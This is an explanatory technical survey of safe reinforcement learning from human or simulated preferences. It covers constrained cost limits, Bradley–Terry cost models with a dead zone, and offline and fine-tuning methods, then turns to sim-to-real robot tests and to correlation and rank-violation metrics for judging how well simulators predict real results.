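Suppose two driving policies make the same trip many times. The fast one earns 100 points per trip for speed and comfort and crashes once in 200 trips. The careful one earns 88 points and crashes once in 10,000 trips. If a single reward subtracts 1,000 points per crash, the fast policy averages 100 − 5 = 95 and the careful one averages 88 − 0.1 = 87.9, so the fast policy scores higher. Now define a separate cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost per trip is the probability of a crash, and set its limit at 0.001. The fast policy's expected cost is five times the limit, while the careful policy's is a tenth of it. Under the single reward, the careful policy would score higher only if the penalty were above about 2,450 points, and a designer would need to know both crash rates to calculate this threshold.

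A common way to enforce the limit is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. So λ is still a penalty weight, but nobody has to guess it. (DROPJ's safety questions, by contrast, feed into a single reward with fixed label weights.)

### What counts as a violation

Safety Gym is a set of MuJoCo tasks in which a robot must reach goals without hitting things. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, and lists Bullet Safety Gym as a variant with more robots in another physics simulator. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, presented a later suite of the same kind. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based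 Constraint Inference*, used six of its tasks, with these limits:

| Task | Aim | What adds 1 to the cost | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid | run forward fast | each step above a set speed | 5 |
| Goal | steer a small robot to a target | hitting a hazard or a vase | 20 |
| Push | push a box to a target | hitting a hazard or a pillar | 35 |
| Button | press the right button | hitting a hazard, a moving obstacle or a wrong button | 40 |

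In the last three tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a new target appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. A policy on Button can therefore average 40 collisions per episode and still count as "safe". All collisions count equally, regardless of force. Because the limit applies to the average, nine episodes without collisions followed by one with 400 would also meet it.

The limits partly reflect what current algorithms can achieve. When Li, Ruan and Geng set a limit of 20 for every task, return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button, even for an agent that received the true cost.

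### Why the Bradley–Terry model underestimates rare, large costs

Li, Ruan and Geng assume that the reward is known but the cost is not. A teacher compares trajectories by safety and also labels each one as safe or unsafe. The cost model learns from both kinds of answer, with the limit moved to zero, so that a trajectory with a learned total cost *C* is unsafe with probability

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

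This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit.

Such a model can rank and classify every episode correctly and still miss a violation. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and nine of an agent's last ten episodes cost 10 each while the tenth cost 150. The average is 24, which exceeds the limit by 4. Relative to the limit, the true costs are −10 for each of the nine episodes and +130 for the tenth. A cost model could assign −1 to each of the nine and +3 to the tenth. These values have the correct order and signs, but they average −0.6, so the agent would appear to be within the limit and training would not correct it.

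Large costs like that 150 are common in these tasks because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is often still among obstacles. The Bradley–Terry model tends to miss this long tail of large costs because fitting barely changes the learned cost once the model predicts an answer well. At a learned cost of 3, the model already gives "unsafe" a probability of 95%.

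To fix this, the researchers add a *dead zone*, δ, replacing *C* with *C* − δ in the formula for unsafe trajectories. With δ = 1, a trajectory with a learned cost of 3 has only an 88% probability of being unsafe, and training pushes the cost up 2.5 times as strongly. They prove that the dead zone always raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories. The proof can't show that these costs are the right size, because an episode that cost 30 and one that cost 300 get the same "unsafe" label. In the example, the tenth episode would need a learned cost above 9 for the average to reveal the violation.

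The final cost depends on δ. On Goal, where the limit is 20, it was 28.1 without a dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The method adjusts δ during policy training, without needing the true cost, so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. It also rewards the cost model for giving varied outputs, because Razin and colleagues found that nearly flat rewards slow training. Without this addition, the final cost on Goal was the same but the return fell from 23.4 to 20.7.

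### Results on the six tasks

The table gives return and then cost, averaged over five runs. *RLSF* is an older method that learns whether each single step is safe.

| Task (limit) | True cost | Plain Bradley–Terry | With dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619, 4.8 | 2,494, 5.6 | 2,367, 4.7 | 2,084, 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057, 4.9 | 2,807, 4.9 | 2,659, 4.6 | 2,415, 3.7 |
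| Humanoid (5) | 5,876, 5.0 | 5,948, 5.9 | 5,247, 4.9 | 4,816, 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 24.3, 27.0 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 4.1, 41.9 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 9.0, 50.8 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 |

Agents trained with the plain model exceeded the limit on five tasks, while those trained with the dead-zone model stayed within it on every task. RLSF overestimated costs, so its agents stayed well within the limits but achieved little on the last three tasks. On Button, the plain model classified trajectories slightly more accurately than the dead-zone model (82% against 80%), yet its agent exceeded the limit by 27%. Classification accuracy is therefore no more reliable for judging a learned cost than for judging a learned reward.

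These are averages over five runs. On Push, the average cost was 34.9 with a standard deviation of 3.1, so some runs probably went over 35. When the limit was a uniform 20, the new method slightly exceeded it on HalfCheetah and Push.

The labelling conditions were also favourable. A program that knew the true cost answered all 20,000 queries without error. It gave 18,000 of those answers before policy training, about recordings of an agent trained on the true cost. No such agent would exist in a field where the cost is unknown. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels on Goal, the new method's learned costs were no closer to the true ones than the plain model's.

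The method also stayed within the limit on two simulated highway tasks, where leaving the road, speeding and driving too close to other cars all add to the cost. The plain model exceeded the limit on both. On one task, however, the two models' cost distributions were almost equally far from the true one, so the missing tail may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Mixed feedback on fixed recordings

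In the tests above, the agent learned its policy by acting in the simulator. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use only recordings. Their method, PreSa, which they presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2026, combines preferences about how well the agent does the task with a safe or unsafe label for each segment. It learns neither a reward nor a cost:

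1. The program trains a reference policy to imitate all the recordings.
2. It scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the recorded actions.
3. It trains the new policy so that preferred segments score higher than rejected ones, and safe segments score above the average and unsafe ones below it.
4. A Lagrange multiplier gives more weight to the safety labels until the scores match them well enough.

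The constraint therefore applies to how well the scores match the labels on old recordings, not to the new policy's expected cost. Gong and colleagues prove that a good match on the recordings carries over to more segments of the same kind, but a new policy may visit states absent from the recordings.

The tests of PreSa covered 38 tasks from Safety Gym, Bullet Safety Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 10,000 simulated comparisons per task. The *normalised cost* is the cost divided by the limit, so values up to 1 are safe. PreSa was safe on 31 tasks, including all nine driving tasks. A version of the usual approach, which learns a reward and a cost and then solves the constrained problem, was safe on at most 12. But PreSa's average normalised cost on the 21 Safety Gym tasks was 1.23, and on Hopper it reached 5.89.

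Plain imitation of the recorded episodes that met the limit was also safe on 31 tasks. On average, it earned more reward than PreSa in Safety Gym (0.34 against 0.25) and Bullet Safety Gym, but less in MetaDrive. Imitation needs a verdict on each whole episode, while PreSa needs verdicts only on segments. The segment verdicts are stricter because the program scales the limit to the segment's length. If the limit is 20 per 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment has a limit of 1, even if the rest of the episode is clean.

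Removing pairs in which the preferred segment was unsafe raised PreSa's average cost on the Bullet tasks from 0.81 to 1.77 and cut its reward from 0.41 to 0.05. Comparisons that involve unsafe behaviour evidently still carry useful information.

People supplied the labels for two further driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. For each pair of clips, they judged task completion, safety and overall quality in separate sessions. They later rated the trained policies' drives without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the overall preferences alone. With roughly 60 drives per method, the difference is about five drives and could be due to chance. PreSa was also trained on more labels per pair.

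### Adding safety to a trained policy

An operator may already have a policy that does its job well but takes risks. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) adjusts such a policy with 100 safe trajectories and only 20 unsafe ones. At each state in a safe trajectory, the program samples an alternative action from the current policy and trains the policy to prefer the recorded action. For unsafe trajectories, it trains the policy to prefer the sampled action instead. Another term in the training objective keeps the policy imitating the safe actions, and without it the return drops sharply early in training.

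On 12 tasks from Safety Gym and Bullet Safety Gym, the original policies' costs averaged 5.7 times the limit. After the adjustment, they averaged 0.36 times the limit, and only CarCircle still exceeded it. Training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for two of the other methods. The reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, from an average of 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues write that the policies keep their expert-level performance. Some loss is unavoidable in tasks that both reward and limit speed. On BallRun, the reward fell by more than half.

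The program picked the trajectories from a large dataset by their true rewards and costs, and the safe ones were among the best at the task. More information therefore went into them than their small number suggests.

### Asking for reasons

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used 350 human comparisons between clips of a simulated robot driving off-road to a goal. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose one and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the researchers added its output, with a small weight, to a hand-written task reward.

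They measured safety as the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle or unsafe area along its whole path, which reflects near misses as well as collisions. The table shows results for the larger of two weights. "Smoothing" means training the reward model to keep its outputs small and steady. Success means reaching the goal in time without a collision. The last column shows how often three people preferred the policy's path in a blind test.

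| Reward model trained on | Clearance | Success | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences, with smoothing | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Preferences and reasons, with smoothing | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Asking people for their reasons increased the clearance, but smoothing alone gave the highest success rate and requires no extra answers. The policy with the largest average clearance also failed in more than a quarter of its attempts. Nayak and colleagues combined everything into one reward and set no minimum clearance, so no path counted as too close during training.

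### Separate costs or a single reward

How much a single reward loses depends on how heavily safety is weighted relative to the task. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated crowds whose members wanted different things, such as different running speeds, but all disliked the same unsafe behaviour. They proved that a reward learned from unlimited answers ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if the shared penalty is large enough. For 1,000-step trajectories with task rewards of at most 1 per step, a penalty above 2,000 is large enough.

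They then added learned rewards to the reward for a new task, on six tasks from Bullet Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. In the table, a task reward of 1 equals the reward earned by an agent that knew the true cost, and a cost of 1 equals the cost incurred by an agent that ignored safety.

| Training signal | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New task and mixed preferences, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
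| New task and safety-only preferences | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Mixed preferences reflect the crowd's own goals as well as its view of safety, and those goals interfere with the new task. Other weights mostly produced either high cost or low task reward, and results worsened when one user supplied ten times as many answers as the others. Lin and Brown avoid the weight by learning a set of policies that suit different users and letting the agent choose among them at each step. Their method achieved a task reward of about 0.93 and a cost of 0.02 to 0.03 without any safety-only answers.

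The safety-only preferences worked well even though the researchers added them to a single reward and set no safety limit. Asking about safety separately can therefore help even if the agent does not solve a constrained problem. However, it requires more answers, and someone has to decide what is safe enough. In the method with the dead zone, that limit is implicit in the teacher's labels rather than stated as a number, so two teachers with different standards would give the agent an unclear limit.

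An operator can test a policy against an explicit limit by counting violations, given enough trials to show that failures are rare. A penalty weight cannot be tested this way, because no observation of the policy shows that a weight of 1,000 was too low. But the count's usefulness depends on how violations are defined and detected. Simulators detect every collision automatically, while on a road or a hospital ward, people or sensors have to notice the harm. Counting each event as one violation would also treat a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian alike.

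## Reward learning carried from simulation to physical robots

Counting failures on a real machine is the most direct check on a simulated score. Researchers have run behaviour learned from preferences on a drone, several robot arms and a four-legged robot. Most of them train the policy in simulation and copy it to the hardware without further training, which they call *zero-shot* transfer. A video of a good run shows that the policy works outside the simulator. Researchers need several policies with different scores, and enough counted trials of each to tell them apart, to find out whether the simulated score predicted that result, and few studies have both.

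### Learning to fly loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly *powerloops*, which are continuous vertical circles. They wrote a reward for this manoeuvre:

$$r=0.5\,v_{\text{circle}}-3\,d_{\text{plane}}-\text{penalty for jerky commands}$$

Here *v*_circle is the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a cap, and *d*_plane is its distance from the circle's plane. In the simulator Flightmare, this formula served as the true reward. One agent trained on it directly, and a simulated teacher used it to compare 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips.

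The standard method in their tests is PrefPPO. Their new method, REC, trains several reward networks (five for the drone) and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. For each clip, the program adds up the networks' average rewards to get a total μ, and combines their disagreement at each step into an uncertainty *u*. It then replaces the Bradley–Terry model with

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}\right)$$

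where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With totals of 2 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model always gives 0.73. REC's formula gives 0.92 if both uncertainties are 0.5, and 0.64 if both are 2.

REC also gives the agent a random bonus in states where the networks disagree, so that the agent explores them. Before each update, it restarts the network that was worst at predicting the newest answers. Like PEBBLE, it lets the agent explore before the first comparison.

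### The same methods on two testbeds

Merk and colleagues added REC's parts one at a time on the simulated quadrotor and Walker-walk, with 1,000 comparisons on each. The table gives the mean best score and standard deviation over three runs, with the normalised return in brackets.

| Method | Walker-walk | Simulated quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 930.7 ± 12.0 | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
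| PrefPPO | 719.0 ± 9.3 (77%) | 238.9 ± 157.5 (55%) |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 777.5 ± 66.2 (84%) | 281.0 ± 187.4 (65%) |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 829.4 ± 55.5 (89%) | 153.9 ± 174.2 (36%) |
| With restarts as well (REC) | 815.1 ± 43.3 (88%) | 382.4 ± 80.8 (88%) |

REC did better than PrefPPO on both testbeds, by 10 percentage points on Walker-walk and 33 on the quadrotor. A team that had tested only on Walker-walk would have picked the better method but expected about a third of the improvement it gave on the quadrotor.

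However, the ranking of the four versions changed. The version without restarts was the best on Walker-walk but the worst on the quadrotor. A team that chose parts based on Walker-walk would have dropped the restarts, and its drone would have reached 36% instead of 88%. Merk and colleagues report that drone agents often fail to get past an initial half-flip, and suggest that restarts matter more on harder tasks because they keep the networks different from one another. They also list the exploration bonus among the parts that helped most on the two testbeds, but adding it on the quadrotor lowered the score by 127 points.

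With only three runs per version, the quadrotor figures are very uncertain. The difference between REC and PrefPPO is 143.5 points, about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The agent trained on the true reward also varied by 190.8 points, which makes the 88% figure uncertain too. The Walker-walk figures vary less. The comparison is weak evidence that the ranking of two methods can stay the same on a different testbed. It is also a reason not to choose a method's components using one easy task.

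### One person's judgement of the loops

A person also taught the drone by comparing pairs of clips from the simulator. The person saw 1,064 pairs and could compare 1,000 of them, and the rest were discarded. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

This person had written the hand-made reward, yet their choices matched it on only 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), excluding 76 ties. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward does not capture what an observer values in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing.

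That is plausible, but the figure comes from one person judging one manoeuvre. The researchers do not report showing any pair twice, so some of the disagreement may come from the person's inconsistency. The program also selected some pairs because the reward networks' predictions about them conflicted, and such pairs may be unusually close. The person also judged something different from what the formula measures. A viewer sees the shape of the path from one angle but cannot see the jerky commands that the formula penalises.

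The low agreement means that the formula may not capture what people want from a loop, so a policy that earns 88% of its reward in simulation may not look better than one that earns 55%. For the human-taught drone, the researchers therefore let the same person choose which saved policy to fly.

### The real flights

The physical drone weighs 220 grams, and its rotors can lift 6.5 times its weight. Merk and colleagues flew four policies on it: one trained on the true reward, one trained with PrefPPO, and two trained with REC, one using the simulated teacher and the other using the person. All four performed continuous powerloops with no further training. The researchers also used human preferences to train a vertical figure-eight, for which they had written no reward, and the drone flew that too. They transferred only the policies to the hardware and used the learned rewards only in simulation.

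The evidence is long-exposure photographs and a video. The paper does not report the number of flights or crashes, or any score for the real loops. For the policies taught by the simulated teacher, the researchers flew the saved version with the highest simulated score, so the PrefPPO policy on the drone was probably much better than the method's 55% average.

The flights show that preferences can produce acrobatics that work on a real drone, a considerable achievement given how unstable drones are. But policies from both methods flew, so the flights cannot show whether REC's higher simulated score makes any difference in the air. One could test this by flying the policy from each training run a fixed number of times and counting the completed loops.

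### Simulated and real success on robot arms

*SENIOR* provides the best evidence on whether simulated scores predict real results, because it reports both for six preference methods. Its own method selects clips that are easy for the teacher to compare because the arm clearly moves, and in a different direction in each. It also rewards the agent for visiting states that the teacher liked but the agent has rarely seen.

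The researchers adjusted Meta-World's doors and boxes to match real ones and retrained every method with a simulated teacher. They then ran the policies on a UR5 arm, using a depth camera and printed markers to locate the objects. Each method attempted each task 20 times, for 480 real trials in total. Each pair of figures in the table gives success in simulation, then success on the arm. RUNE and MRN extend PEBBLE, M-RUNE combines them, QPA draws its queries from recent behaviour, and M-SENIOR adds the new method to MRN.

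| Method | Door Open | Door Close | Box Open | Box Close | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 95%, 50% | 95%, 45% | 80%, 30% | 50%, 10% | 80%, 34% |
| MRN | 95%, 55% | 95%, 80% | 85%, 35% | 60%, 30% | 84%, 50% |
| RUNE | 100%, 40% | 100%, 65% | 80%, 40% | 60%, 30% | 85%, 44% |
| M-RUNE | 100%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 90%, 55% | 65%, 35% | 89%, 58% |
| QPA | 100%, 30% | 100%, 95% | 90%, 35% | 80%, 35% | 93%, 49% |
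| M-SENIOR | 100%, 85% | 100%, 100% | 90%, 90% | 100%, 60% | 98%, 84% |

Simulation greatly overestimated real performance. Averaged over all methods and tasks, the success rate was 88% in simulation and 53% on physical robots. On Door Open, four policies all scored 100% in simulation, so those scores could not distinguish between them, but their real success rates ranged from 30% to 85%.

The methods' ranking changed less than their scores between simulation and physical robots. M-SENIOR had the highest average in both settings, and PEBBLE had the lowest. QPA dropped from second place to fourth, but it had only one fewer success than MRN in 80 attempts. Twenty trials per task are too few to tell whether such small differences are real, although they are enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 40% one.

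For each method, the researchers ran only the best policy from all its training runs, so a team that trained each method once could see a different ranking. They attribute M-SENIOR's success to better tolerance of noisy real-world input, but did not test this explanation separately.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, avoided this selection. On a Franka arm, they tested the policies from five training runs in 20 physical episodes each, counting success as coming within 5 centimetres of the target. The preferences were again simulated. Their method starts from an existing reward *r*₀ and learns a correction:

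$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

The existing reward can be an engineer's rough guess, a formula written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. It guides the agent towards the task early on, so the teacher has more useful behaviour to compare. Cao and colleagues report high real success rates after fewer training steps than PEBBLE needed.

### Reusing answers from earlier tasks

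Collecting comparisons for every new task takes a lot of human time, so other teams have tried to reuse old ones. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) fit a reward model to comparisons from many earlier tasks, looking for starting weights that let the model adapt to a new task in a few training steps. On Meta-World, this cut the number of comparisons needed for a new task about twentyfold.

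They then trained policies for a simulated Franka arm and moved them to a real one. The tasks were to reach a point and to push a block to a point. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final distance from the goal, in centimetres.

| Task | New method | PEBBLE | Limit for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | 2.5 |
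| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | 5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | 5 |

The new method came closer than the other to all four goals, but its average distance from each goal exceeded the researchers' limit for success. Each method had 16 trials for each reaching goal and 8 for each pushing goal. Both did much better on the second pushing goal, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table. Physical trials therefore also test how accurately the robot's cameras locate objects, which reward learning cannot improve.

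A program generated all the preferences for the arm, including 6,000 comparisons for each of 75 earlier reaching goals, so the saving depends on having many earlier comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh tested human teachers only in simulation. Four people taught a simulated two-jointed arm, each giving 48 answers per method, and results were worse when a person agreed with the true reward on fewer than about 75% of pairs.

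*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needed much less data from earlier tasks, and that data came from people. Graduate students and staff with some experience of robot arms compared 100 pairs of clips for each earlier task and none for the new one. The program turns the difference between the two clips in a pair into a short list of numbers. It matches each new pair to labelled pairs with similar patterns of differences, copies their labels, and gives less weight to uncertain matches. On a real Kinova Jaco2 arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on one task and 6 of 10 on another. PEARL, an older transfer method, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. Ten trials per task are few, but the difference between 13 and 3 successes in 20 trials is unlikely to be due to chance.

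*PRIMT*, which uses pre-trained models as teachers, trained policies to lift and stack blocks in Robosuite, varying the simulated physics and adding sensor noise and delays. Each policy then ran ten times on a physical arm of the same kind, with the blocks in different positions. For safety, the controller discarded any action that turned or accelerated the arm too sharply. This safeguard is sensible, but the trials tested the policy together with it, so the success rate would no longer apply if an operator removed it. The number of discarded actions would also be a useful result.

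### Moving the reward instead of the policy

Tung and colleagues moved the rewards from their user study to a physical robot arm and delivery robot. A video shows the robots using these rewards, but the paper gives no trial counts or scores for the physical robots, so it is unclear how reliably they avoided laptops and roads.

Researchers can also keep collecting preferences on the physical robot. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports collecting preferences and fine-tuning policies in real-world experiments. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), Cosner, Tucker and colleagues began in simulation and continued on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles.

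The A1 already had a walking controller and a *safety filter*, which changes a planned command as little as possible while limiting how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Preferences tuned four settings of this filter, α, φ, *a* and *b*. For a robot heading straight at an obstacle without turning, the filter's condition reduces to a limit on its forward speed *v*:

$$(1+b)\,v\le\alpha h-\varphi-a$$

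Here *h* is the remaining safety margin in metres. A higher α permits a faster approach, and higher values of the other settings make the robot more cautious. Values derived from worst-case theory kept the simulated robot safe but stopped it from making progress.

In each round the robot tried three combinations of settings. A user said which runs were better and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The program then estimated how much the user would like other combinations, and tried only those it predicted, with fair confidence, to be safe. The last column below gives the formula's result for a margin of 0.3 metres and a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second.

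| Setting | Runs | Preferred α, φ, *a*, *b* | Speed towards the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90 | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015 | must back away |
| Laboratory | 21 | 4, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.2 m/s |
| Outdoors, on grass | 9 | 5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.3 m/s |

The preferred settings became less cautious with each move to a new environment. If the researchers had frozen the settings chosen in simulation, the real robot might have been more cautious than the user wanted. The change may partly reflect the additional answers, since learning continued from one environment to the next. The evidence is also limited because there were only nine outdoor runs.

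Cosner and colleagues recorded the smallest safety margin in each run, which is a more useful measure of safety than a success rate. But the user decided when the robot was good enough, and the researchers did not then run the final settings a fixed number of times to count failures, though they tested those settings with other obstacle arrangements and showed the results on video.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

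Nobody appears to have published a test on public roads of a driving policy learned from preferences. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues, some of them researchers at the carmaker Li Auto, adjusted a driving planner to match a chosen style, such as assertive overtaking. They scored it on NavSim, a benchmark for planned driving paths. Their reward measures how close the planned path is to a recorded one in that style, so it includes no separate judgement of safety.

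*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using a passenger's emotions to set the weights of three driving costs. It assumes that the passenger prefers whichever trip has the higher average emotion score, and learns the weights from these preferences. In the tests, simulated passenger profiles generated the scores. A real passenger might feel calm during a dangerous manoeuvre because they had not noticed the danger.

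The physical robots in these studies flew loops, walked around obstacles, travelled along delivery routes or handled objects, and none worked in a safety-critical domain. The A1 experiment comes closest in its methods, but its robot moved slowly and a wrong setting was unlikely to cause serious harm. Cosner and colleagues therefore treated an unsafe run as undesirable rather than catastrophic, so their program avoids settings that look unsafe but could still try one.

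Two medical applications of preference-based tuning are adjusting the walking patterns of exoskeletons and adjusting spinal cord stimulation. In both, a single bad trial could injure the person giving the preferences. Stricter algorithms exclude any setting they cannot show to be safe in advance, but they may also exclude settings that are safe and better for the patient.

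## Measuring how well a simulator predicts real behaviour

The drone's powerloops show that a policy trained in simulation can fly a real drone, but not whether a higher score in simulation means better real flight. To test this, researchers run the same policies in the simulator and on the real machine, from matching starting positions, and compare the results. If the results agree, a team can use the simulator to choose among similar policies and run slow physical trials only on the best ones.

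### Correlation and rank violation

Suppose four policies succeed at these rates on a robot and in two invented simulators:

| Policy | Robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The *Pearson correlation* r measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots the simulated results *S* against the real results *R*:

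$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The robot's rates average 50% and differ from that average by 30, 10, −10 and −30 points. Simulator 1's rates also average 50%, with differences of 20, 30, −10 and −40 points. The products of the paired differences add up to 2,200. The squared differences add up to 2,000 for the robot and 3,000 for the simulator, so r = 2,200 / √(2,000 × 3,000) = 0.90. For simulator 2, r is exactly 1.

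Despite its correlation of 0.90, simulator 1 puts the wrong policy first. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator and the robot put policies *i* and *j* in different orders, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the worst such mistake, measured by the real difference between the two policies, and then averages over all *N* policies. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, whose real rates differ by 0.2, and makes no other mistake, so its MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.1. Simulator 2 has an MMRV of 0, the best possible score. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good adds little to the MMRV, which is sensible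 because chance alone can easily reverse their order.

Neither measure shows whether a simulator's success rates are too high or too low overall. Simulator 2 scores perfectly on both, yet policy A fails once in 20 attempts in the simulator and once in five in reality. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which compares policies for a surgical robot in a learned simulator and on the robot itself, adds the *mean bias error*, the average of *S* − *R*. This is 37.5 points for simulator 2. It is 0 for simulator 1 because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. Simulator 2 is still the better choice for picking the best of the four policies, but it would badly mislead a team deciding whether A is safe enough to release.

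Small samples make these figures less precise than they look. With only four policies, the usual approximate 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from −0.45 to almost 1. Success rates measured in real trials are also noisy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error after 20 trials is 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would probably show some rank violations.

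### Habitat and SIMPLER

An early study of this kind used Habitat, a simulator for robots that move through buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made a 3D scan of a laboratory and loaded it into Habitat. They then tested nine navigation policies on the same routes in the real and simulated laboratories, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took about 40 hours.

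Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.18. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it hit something. After the researchers switched off sliding and tuned the noise in the simulated robot's movements, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose these settings using the same nine policies, so 0.844 may somewhat overstate the correlation for new policies.

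Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, which simulates two common laboratory robot-arm setups. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements closely and placed photographs of the real background behind it. Across six policies for one of the robots, the average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.056. Judging the same policies by how well they predicted recorded human actions gave a correlation with real performance of only 0.308.

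The agreement did not hold for every later policy. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink, yet often succeeded on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two other simulators, using five newer policies, nine tasks and 1,115 real trials. The Spearman correlation, which applies the formula for r to the policies' ranks, averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

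Averages also hide how much agreement depends on the test conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting and image quality. A published correlation therefore applies to the policies, tasks and conditions tested, and a team with a new kind of policy has to check it again.

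A simulator predicts real behaviour much better when it matches the real setup. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), results from a general collection of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots. For simulations of the robots' actual tasks, the correlation was 0.895. The standard walking and reaching tasks resemble the general collection more than the matched simulations.

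### Reconstructed scenes and learned simulators

Building a matched simulator by hand takes a lot of work. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by reconstructing a scene from a few minutes of video and adding a physics simulator, which takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time. The paper tests general-purpose policies, which receive camera images and a written instruction. The correlation between their simulated and real performance was 0.9 on average and 0.81 in the worst of six scenes. On Libero, an older set of simulated tasks, nearly all these policies scored between 90% and 95%, even though their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

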